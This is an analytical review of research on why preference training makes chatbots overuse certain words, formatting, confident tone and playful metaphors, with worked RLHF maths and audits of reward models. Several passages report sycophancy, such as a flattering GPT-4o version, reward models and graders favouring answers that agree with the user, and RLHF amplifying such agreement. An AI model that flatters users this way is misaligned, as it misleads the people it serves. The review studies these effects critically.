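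Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Ninety percent lived in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each person chose one version from each of 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, most for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the marked version over the plain one in 52.4 percent of these.

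### How much the second experiment shows

Juzek and Ward's main test, a chi-square test, treats the 4,039 ratings as independent coin flips. On that assumption, a preference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But about 135 people judged each pair. If one marked abstract was clearer than its partner, most of the 135 would choose it for that reason, and the test would count each choice as separate evidence about the words.

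Their second test, a mixed model, allows for differences between pairs and between people. It puts the share choosing the marked version at 0.524, with a z of 33.2, which is the distance between the estimate and a comparison value, measured in standard errors. That looks overwhelming, but the comparison value is zero. The test rules out only that nobody ever chose the marked version. An even split would be 0.5, and the published figures are enough to redo the calculation. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so:

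z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a lean at least this large about 13 percent of the time, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 49 to 55.5 percent, is consistent with either a small preference for the marked words or no preference.

Adding raters would have done little to reduce the standard error because, with only 30 pairs, most of it comes from differences between them. In the mixed model, the share choosing the marked version varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Juzek and Ward would have needed roughly 100 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lean of 2.4 points.

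The pairs with "nuanced" are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. That word rose the most between Base and Instruct, and a single use adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average marked abstract scored in total. If raters' tastes had driven the increases, the preference should have been strongest here. But participants chose the marked version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5 percent in the other pairs. (The averages imply about 8 such pairs out of 30.) Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" may have done. The people who labeled Meta's preference data may not have been suspicious of the word. If that is right, experiments on present-day raters measure tastes that years of AI prose have already changed, so they are a poor guide to the preferences used to train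 the earlier models.

Even a clear preference among raters for these words would not show that preference training put them into Llama, because Instruct differs from Base in SFT and safety training as well as in DPO. Juzek and Ward reply that none of the other differences is known to cause overuse of words. This argument is weak because models now write many of the example answers that developers use for SFT. If Meta's example answers came from a model that already wrote "underscore" and "nuanced", Instruct could have learned the words before preference training. To separate the effects of SFT and preference training, researchers need to test a model saved between the two stages. Juzek and Ward did not test one, though they mention that OLMo and Falcon, two other open families, would now also be good choices for comparing base and instruction-tuned models.

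The pairs also differ in more than the marked words. They are separate abstracts, chosen because their vocabularies were far apart, and a text with more "firstly" and "secondly" may be easier to follow. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no obvious pattern of this kind, but they do not rule it out. Using two versions of the same abstract, with "underscore" replaced by "show" in one and nothing else changed, would isolate the effect of the word choice better.

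### Agreement and familiar wording

Researchers have more evidence on whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, as the flattering version of GPT-4o often did. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, all else being equal. The crowdworkers' choices also favored more truthful answers.

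Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that persuasively agreed with the user, and five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and not letting the crowdworkers look anything up. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, the experiment measures how easily a persuasive argument for a false claim misleads people, and is weak evidence of how much they enjoy hearing that they are right.

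In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Meta, reexamined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Because agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery, they had a language model judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

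| Dataset and who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users voting on a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so many of the crowdworkers were rewarding answers that were right to agree. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, people who made a mistaken claim about, for example, a quarrel with a friend strongly favored the answer that took their side. This may be because Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click a thumbs-up. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in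 the models that wrote the answers, which could also explain the contrast.

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and they measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model assigns to it. They assume that the reward a rater gives has three parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

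If α is above zero, raters favor the more typical of two equally useful answers. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so an α of zero is very unlikely.

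The size of the effect is harder to judge. If α applies to the raw average per token, raters would prefer an answer whose tokens are each about 10 percent more probable over an equally correct one about 51.4 percent of the time. Equally correct answers can also differ in other ways. A clumsy, incomplete or slightly off-topic answer is probably less typical too, so marking it down does not show a bias toward the familiar.

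Typicality bias, a preference for text that is probable under the base model, would help to explain why chatbots repeat the same few jokes and story openings. It would not explain why Llama Instruct writes "nuanced", because the base model hardly ever used that word and the bias should if anything favor a plainer alternative. Nor would it explain goblins in debugging advice, where it would favor the more familiar "bug".

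### Length, formatting, confidence and jokes

Researchers check length more often than any other feature, and the preference for longer answers is usually modest. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, reports that human annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also reports a tendency to favor longer answers in its English data.

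Raters who choose longer answers may not prefer length itself, since longer answers often contain more content. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also longer 99.3 percent of the time, so it was impossible to tell from the annotators' choices whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then collected 300 more judgments on pairs in which the weaker answer was longer. They warn that this still doesn't isolate length, because the added words may contain useful analysis.

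In the broadest survey of raters' preferences, *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reduced the difference between two answers to a handful of features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was equal.

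Formatting had large effects. On Chatbot Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower when the other answer used bullet points. But raters disagreed about this more than about anything else Movva and colleagues measured, and an estimated 18 percent of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs. A chatbot trained on the pooled choices would give that minority bullet points too.

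These are correlations, and answers with headings may also be better organized. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of formatting. It used 30 pairs built to compare an answer in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings and bullets, with another version. Two people chose the markdown version in 57 percent of their 60 verdicts, which is well within the range of chance. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The human sample is very small, but the result suggests that a formatting habit could come from an automated grader even where people have little preference.

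*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment on how a confident tone affects human raters. The researchers had several models answer prompts under hidden instructions to sound authoritative, cautious, technical, or as simple as if speaking to a child. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, another group marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. Quality ratings rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). These correlations alone can't show which caused which, since a good answer may also come across as more assertive. The finding about missed errors is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone.

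Movva and colleagues found similar preferences in existing data. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher.

None of these studies tests whether people prefer playful metaphors, with or without creatures. The closest evidence is on jokes, and it varies greatly by setting. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke in place of advice raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone with jokes and emojis did well on Arena but was the most disliked feature compared in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that the strongest predictor of success was whether a comment "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" on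 Reddit and educational content in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters might therefore enjoy a phrase like "legal goblin" that HH-RLHF crowdworkers might find silly.

A goblin in a debugging answer also differs somewhat from a joke that replaces advice, because the answer still contains the advice. A direct experiment would cost little by the standards of this field. Researchers could show two groups of raters about 100 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention a creature. One group would get ordinary instructions about helpfulness, and the other would judge the answers by OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. If only the second group favored the creatures, the preference would come from the instructions rather than the raters' own taste.

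### Why raters might have these tastes

The best-known explanation for "delve" is the raters' dialect. Companies hire many raters in Africa, and in 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" might be more common in the English these raters speak, particularly in Nigeria. Raters would then be choosing or writing what sounds normal to them. Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common.

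This test could have detected a very large difference between dialects but not a moderate one, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appears about once per million words on Wikipedia. If the true rate in some dialect were three times that, about one in five collections of this size would still contain the word once or not at all.

Nearly all participants in the second experiment lived in Africa, but there was no comparison group, so it doesn't settle the dialect hypothesis either. Testing the hypothesis would require showing the same pairs to people in Lagos and London and checking whether those in Lagos favored the marked words more. For the hypothesis to hold, raters must also have judged or written a lot of text in which "delve" could come up, and only the companies know whether they did.

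Juzek and Ward raise the raters' age as another possible explanation. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so language models might have sped up an existing change by spreading the preferences of a younger generation. But the earlier rise was in published writing, much of it by scientists, so it doesn't necessarily reflect young people's preferences. The participants in both experiments were about 30 on average, and comparing the older ones with the younger would be a first step in testing the explanation.

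Haste is a more plausible explanation. Labeling companies often pay little and set tight deadlines, and a tired rater can spot "underscores" in a paragraph much faster than a mistake in its reasoning. Juzek and Ward's experiment may have hidden this effect. They paid about $15 an hour, removed everyone who failed the attention checks, and dropped any rating made in less than 40 percent of the minimum time needed to read the texts, a cutoff of roughly 15 seconds for two abstracts of that length. These rules are good for getting clean data, but if hasty raters are the ones who go by vocabulary, the exclusions removed the people most likely to show the preference. Comparing the quickest ratings with the slowest, or giving half of the participants a time limit, would test this.

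Haste explains why a rater would use a shortcut, but not why the shortcut would be a word like "nuanced" or a confident tone. Juzek and Ward suggest that people take style as a sign of quality. People who write fluent scientific prose have usually had some training, so before chatbots it was reasonable to trust such prose a little more. The strongest support for this explanation comes from the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers overestimated the accuracy of confident answers. Trusting complex language was partly justified, because the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers.

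It is difficult to say when a rater's taste is a mistake. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where people compare chatbots, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that an answer's style can bias votes but is hard to separate from what users really want. Someone who votes for bullet points may be misled by a tidy appearance, or may find them easier to read on a phone.

Polished academic prose is also a weaker sign of quality when chatbots can write it whether or not the content is any good. Once readers learn this, the words typical of such prose may start to count against a text. This may already have happened with the Indian participants who avoided abstracts that opened with "delve". Juzek and Ward mention raters' reactions and deliberate action by OpenAI as possible reasons why GPT-4o-mini used "delves" so much less than ChatGPT-3.5 did. If raters' reactions were the reason, they did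 not stop the model from overusing other words, since "underscore" became far more common in it.

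## How a slight preference can become a frequent habit

In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, raters chose the version with the marked words 52.4 percent of the time, so their preference was slight, if there was one at all. Llama Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base model. Training with rewards could turn a slight preference into such a large increase because it multiplies the odds of a feature, and the multiplier grows exponentially with the strength of the preference.

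### From choices to a reward gap

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of being chosen, so a 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096.

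Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − beta × divergence from the reference model

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model, averaged over the answers the trained model writes. An answer whose probability rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 contributes ln(100), or about 4.6.

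*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − beta × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

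Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived the same form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later largely rediscovered it. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing one answer's new probability by another's removes the unknown constant, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show. The same step works for all answers with a certain feature against all answers without it, provided that the feature adds the same amount to the reward of any answer:

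log-odds after training = log-odds in the reference model + reward gap / beta

The odds are the probability that an answer has the feature divided by the probability that it doesn't. The reference model's log-odds come from the pretraining text and example answers it was trained on, and the reward gap comes from the labels or the grader, so data and feedback both contribute to the result. The developers choose beta. If the reference model never produced the feature, its log-odds would be minus infinity, and no reward could make the feature appear. Language models give almost any text a tiny probability, but a metaphor with a probability of one in a billion probably won't occur even once in a million rollouts, in which case training can't reward it.

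### One answer in a thousand

Suppose the reference model uses a certain feature in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and raters prefer answers with the feature 52.4 percent of the time.

| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 94% |

The raters have the same very slight preference in every row. The feature would reach half of all answers at a beta of about 0.014, which is the reward gap divided by 6.9, the difference in log-odds between 1 in 1,000 and an even split. The starting frequency matters just as much. A feature that began in one in a million answers would reach only about 0.012 percent of them at a beta of 0.02.

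Developers have used betas across this whole range. The usual setting for DPO is 0.1. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, tested 0.04, which was once the default in a popular training library. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason to choose small values. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 would make the better answer more than 10⁴³ times more likely relative to the other at the optimum, but real training runs stop long before that point. Betas are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

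The formula also gives the preference needed to produce a given increase. If preference training alone had caused the 29-fold rise in "underscore", the reward gap divided by beta would be about 3.4. Raters would have needed to prefer the word about 58 percent of the time at a beta of 0.1, and only 51.7 percent at 0.02. The weak preference in the experiment is therefore compatible with the increase in Llama, but only if beta is fairly small. The formula explains "nuanced" less well, because it predicts that a word raters tend to avoid will become rarer.

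### How far to trust the numbers

The exponential magnifies the uncertainty in the 52.4 percent figure along with the preference, so very little can be predicted from the experiment about how common the habit should become. At a beta of 0.02, the bottom of the confidence interval, 49 percent, would reduce the feature from 1 in 1,000 answers to about 1 in 7,400, while the top, 55.5 percent, would put it in 98 percent of answers.

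The figure also applies to a group of words together. If four words shared the preference equally, each would have a gap of 0.024, and even at a beta of 0.02, each word's odds would rise only 3.3-fold.

Converting an overall percentage into a single gap also assumes that raters favor the feature about equally in every pair. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the learned gap depends on the average of the log-odds across pairs, so a few pairs in which the feature loses heavily can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly. Suppose answers with goblins win 57 percent of the time in nine-tenths of pairs, but only 5 percent of the time in the other tenth, where the user asks about a bereavement. Raters choose the answer with goblins in 51.8 percent of all comparisons, yet the average gap is slightly negative. Juzek and Ward's pairs varied much less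 than this, so their estimate would hardly change.

The rewards of individual answers vary too, and with a small beta the highest-scoring answers have the most influence on the result. In a made-up example, every answer without a goblin scores 0. Nine in ten goblin answers score −0.1 because the joke isn't funny, and the tenth scores 0.3 because it is very funny. Goblin answers are worse on average, and at a beta of 1 training makes them slightly rarer. At a beta of 0.1 training multiplies their odds by 2.3, because the very funny answers get a weight of exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20, which more than makes up for the low scores of the others. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this argument, which implies that someone who looks only at average rewards can be wrong even about the direction of the change.

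### Features that accompany good answers

Because a score covers a whole answer, a word that appears more often in high-scoring answers keeps becoming more common, even if it contributed nothing to the score. In the exact formula given by Shapira and colleagues, the change in a feature's frequency is proportional to the covariance between having the feature and exp(reward / beta) in the reference model's answers. The covariance is positive whenever the feature tends to accompany high rewards, whatever the reason.

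Suppose that 10 percent of the reference model's answers are playful, that 1 percent of playful answers mention a goblin, and that no other answers do. Goblins then appear in 0.1 percent of all answers. Raters prefer playful answers 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, and are indifferent to goblins. At a beta of 0.1, training makes 94 percent of answers playful, and goblins appear in 0.94 percent of answers, more than nine times as often as before.

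This kind of growth has a limit. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had before training, however small beta is. Equally playful answers with and without a goblin therefore stay in the same proportion, so goblins can't appear in more than 1 percent of answers in this example. The limit wouldn't apply if the reward favored goblins themselves.

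This suggests a way to test whether OpenAI's Nerdy reward favored creatures or only playfulness, a question OpenAI left open. OpenAI could group its rollouts by playfulness and check whether, among equally playful answers, the share that mention a creature was higher late in training than early on. A rising share would suggest that the reward favored something more specific than playfulness, while a steady share would suggest that it favored only playfulness. The test would be imperfect because real training only approximates the optimum and a chance run of good goblin answers could also raise the share.

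### Spread to other prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt can also make "goblin" more likely under other prompts. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the answers to each prompt as a separate distribution.

The simplest version of this would add the same amount to the log-odds of a goblin appearing in an answer, whatever the prompt. If that amount were 0.96, as in the example with a beta of 0.1, the rate under the Nerdy prompt would rise from 20 to 51 per thousand answers, and the rate elsewhere would rise from 0.25 to 0.65 per thousand. Each rate would be about 2.5 or 2.6 times as high as before. OpenAI saw nearly equal relative increases with and without the Nerdy prompt, as a shared change of this kind would produce.

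The penalty for straying from the reference model should limit this spread, because mentioning a goblin in response to an ordinary prompt would increase the penalty without earning any reward. But the penalty applies only to prompts used in training, and even there it is weak if beta is small. How far a habit spreads therefore depends partly on the mixture of training prompts, and the theory gives no general estimate.

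### Compounding over generations

Each new round of training may have a new reference model. If the second round starts from the result of the first and has the same reward gap, the gap divided by beta counts twice:

log-odds after two rounds = original log-odds + 2 × reward gap / beta

Two rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round at 0.05, and five rounds the same effect as one at 0.02. In the example, five cautious rounds would take the habit from 0.1 percent of answers to about 11 percent, although no single round would multiply its odds by more than 2.6. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in image generators when developers keep updating the reference model.

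Reusing rollouts as SFT data can carry the habit from one model generation to the next, as in the feedback loop that OpenAI described for goblins. The habit compounds fully only if the new model fully reproduces the old one's frequencies. If half of the new model's example answers came from rollouts and half from writing with the original rate of 0.1 percent, it would start at 0.18 percent instead of 0.26, and a second round would take it to 0.47 percent instead of 0.68.

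Keeping only the better rollouts applies the reward again. Shapira and colleagues analyze the case where a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This selection favors the same features that reinforcement learning does, but its effect in one step is limited because the chosen answer can contain a goblin only if at least one of the N answers does. Keeping the best of 8 can therefore raise a habit's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to at most 8 in 1,000.

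### The optimization method as a further cause

In all these examples, changing beta or the number of rounds changes the habit while the raters and the training text stay the same. By the usual test of causation, this makes the optimization method a separate cause from feedback and data.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. A model that only maximizes reward will always give the majority's answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also conclude that reward training collapses the model's output unless there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty helps, but the model reproduces the raters' proportions only if beta, the penalty's weight,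 is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer.

Otherwise the trained model can follow the majority's preference too little or too much. Suppose that the reference model uses bullet points 90 percent of the time and 70 percent of raters prefer paragraphs. At a beta of 1, the trained model still uses bullet points 79 percent of the time. If the reference model uses each format equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer bullet points, the trained model uses them 98 percent of the time at a beta of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically disappears, preference collapse. It can happen even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better labels would not prevent it.

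Experiments with Llama-2-7B suggest that the reference model is often far from neutral. When two answers were drawn for the same prompt, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities. Replacing most of the penalty with a term that rewards variety reduced the mismatch (KL divergence) between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. A purer version of this method matched preferences exactly in theory but sometimes produced nonsense, including an answer that repeated "thank" over and over.

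Other researchers explain the problem slightly differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case a small beta favors concentrating on a few high-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize the raters' bias toward familiar text. These explanations are compatible, because the effect of the raters' bias depends on beta. If that bias adds α × ln(probability under the reference model) to the reward, the formula raises every old probability to the power 1 + α / beta. With both α and beta at 0.1, a phrase that was 4 times as likely as its rival becomes 16 times as likely.

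A loss of variety after training may have causes other than the training objective. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the concentration present at the objective's optimum from errors that arise because a model had limited data or never reached that optimum. Only these errors can disappear with more data. Whether the optimum is more concentrated than human writing depends on the reward, the reference model and the human writing used for comparison.

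### Words that nobody preferred

Preference training can also make words more frequent for reasons the formula leaves out. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. On new lists, the trained model put the best answer first 99.5 percent of the time. But when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample.

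The researchers traced this to the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers it uses to score each possible next token. Training had shifted the hidden state by nearly the same amount at every position, for every prompt, and in both good and bad answers. A ranking loss depends on the difference between the scores of better and worse answers, so a shift that lowers both barely affects it. In four runs that collapsed, the shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 but changed the difference between answers by less than 3, so training did little to stop the shift from growing. The output layer converts the shift into a boost for certain tokens, and a token can take over once its boost exceeds the lead of the token the model would otherwise have chosen.

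To test whether the shift caused the collapse, Li and colleagues added it to an untrained copy of the base model. This made "textt" dominate the answers to every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the resulting boost from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100 percent to 0. The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models. Twelve settled on a single token, and the other two mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash", which matched the subject of the training data.

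Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times as much training, although it also showed a smaller shift. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how long each method keeps pushing the answers apart. Their main ranking loss stops only when the better answer's average log-probability per token is about 42 higher than the worse answer's, while DPO at its usual setting stops at about 0.3. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent the collapse. SimPO, whose limit lies between the two, collapsed when it was used to train all the parameters of base models for long enough, but not when it started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which is how developers normally use it.

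Collapse cannot explain the habits of commercial models, because no company would release a chatbot that repeats "textt", but a milder shift might. In the SimPO run that started after SFT, the shift raised no token's score by more than 4.3, which is far too little to cause collapse. But a rise of 4.3 relative to the alternatives would multiply a token's odds by about 74, enough to turn a rare word into a habit. This remains a conjecture, because Li and colleagues measured collapse and general text quality, not the overuse of ordinary words. Researchers could test it by listing the words that the shift boosts most and checking whether the model overuses them when the labels show no preference for them.

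### What can be predicted and what has to be measured

The theory most clearly predicts the direction of change, and Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on sycophancy. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then had an SFT model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. These results are good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change, though the experiment tested selection among finished replies and not a full training run.

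Predicting how frequent a habit will become requires its frequency in the reference model, the reward gap, beta, and some measure of how close training came to the optimum. OpenAI has published none of these for the goblins. The frequencies before and after training would give only the reward gap divided by beta, so a strong preference with a large beta could produce the same frequencies as a slight preference with a small beta.

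Even a measured reward gap would not show that raters caused it, because a reward model can exaggerate the preferences in its labels or have preferences that came from elsewhere. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep some of the biases of the language models they start from. The reward gap in the formula may therefore come partly from pretraining text.

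## Audits of what reward models prefer

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can audit it by giving it two answers to the same question and comparing the scores. The scores show which answer training would favor, without the auditor having to train a chatbot. An audit shows which features raise the score, but not why. To separate the raters' taste from the reward model's error, the auditor also has to find out which answer people choose when the two differ in only one feature.

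### Giving people and reward models the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They tested four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and, separately, three general language models used as automated graders.

The researchers made their counterfactual pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. Suppose GPT-4o has answered a question about the benefits of exercise. It rewrites the answer with more jargon, so that "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis", and then rewrites that version to take the jargon out. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing the jargon version with the original answer, because the first rewrite may also have smoothed a clumsy sentence or dropped an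 example. Changes that any rewrite introduces should mostly cancel because both texts are rewrites, but they may not cancel completely, since one text was rewritten once and the other twice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two percentages for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human judges choose different versions.

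A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If people choose the jargon version in 20 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in a different 20, the skew is the same, but they disagree on 40 pairs, so miscalibration is 40 percent.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those were about research on language processing and needed expert knowledge. This is a weakness, since the researchers knew what they were looking for.

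On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, but the rate varied greatly by feature. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. If a chatbot trained with one of these reward models used too many lists, it would not be because the reward model favored lists more than people do when they compare two answers.

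The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, while people chose it only 20.9 percent of the time. The reward models chose the vague version about 61 percent of the time. For both jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Automated graders chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaced a reward model with an automated grader might therefore get less jargon and more flattery, or the reverse, depending on the models.

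The reward models chose the plain version slightly more often, so the jargon figure shows that they were too tolerant of jargon, not that they preferred it. Whether training would make jargon more common depends on the average score difference, which skew doesn't measure. A reward model that subtracted 0.1 points for jargon in 53 of 100 pairs and added 1 point in the other 47 would have a skew of 47 percent but would still push a chatbot toward jargon.

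### How reliable the human majority was

A disagreement of 39.4 percent sounds high, but the right comparison is not zero, because the human votes were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so their rate would be:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75 percent

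The judges' rate was 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy. On these features, the majority's verdict on any one pair is close to random, although the total over 100 pairs still shows what people tend to prefer. People generally dislike padding, but a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would still have disagreed with the majority on about 34 percent of the length pairs. The jargon result is more reliable. A reward model that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people on about 21 percent of pairs, while the actual reward models disagreed on more than 50 percent.

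There are two possible problems with the pairs. First, to make an answer vaguer, the researchers asked GPT-4o to touch briefly on a wider range of points. The vague answer in their published example runs through a series of labeled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", so the reward models may have favored it for its breadth or list-like layout rather than its vagueness. Second, the appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing lists should be. If GPT-4o really received that instruction, many of the "plain" versions would have kept their lists. However, people and reward models shared a strong preference between the versions, which suggests that the layouts did differ and that the mistake is only in the appendix.

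Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The difference in sign is more informative than the difference in size, because people's choices vary from one judge to the next, which weakens any correlation, while a reward model always gives the same text the same score.

### Who labeled the training pairs

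Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs to find out where the models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labeled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labeled as preferred 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers describe these labels as human choices and conclude that standard training on human feedback magnifies small patterns in the data.

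However, people supplied few of the labels. All four reward models were trained on a public collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled from existing datasets for *Skywork-Reward*.

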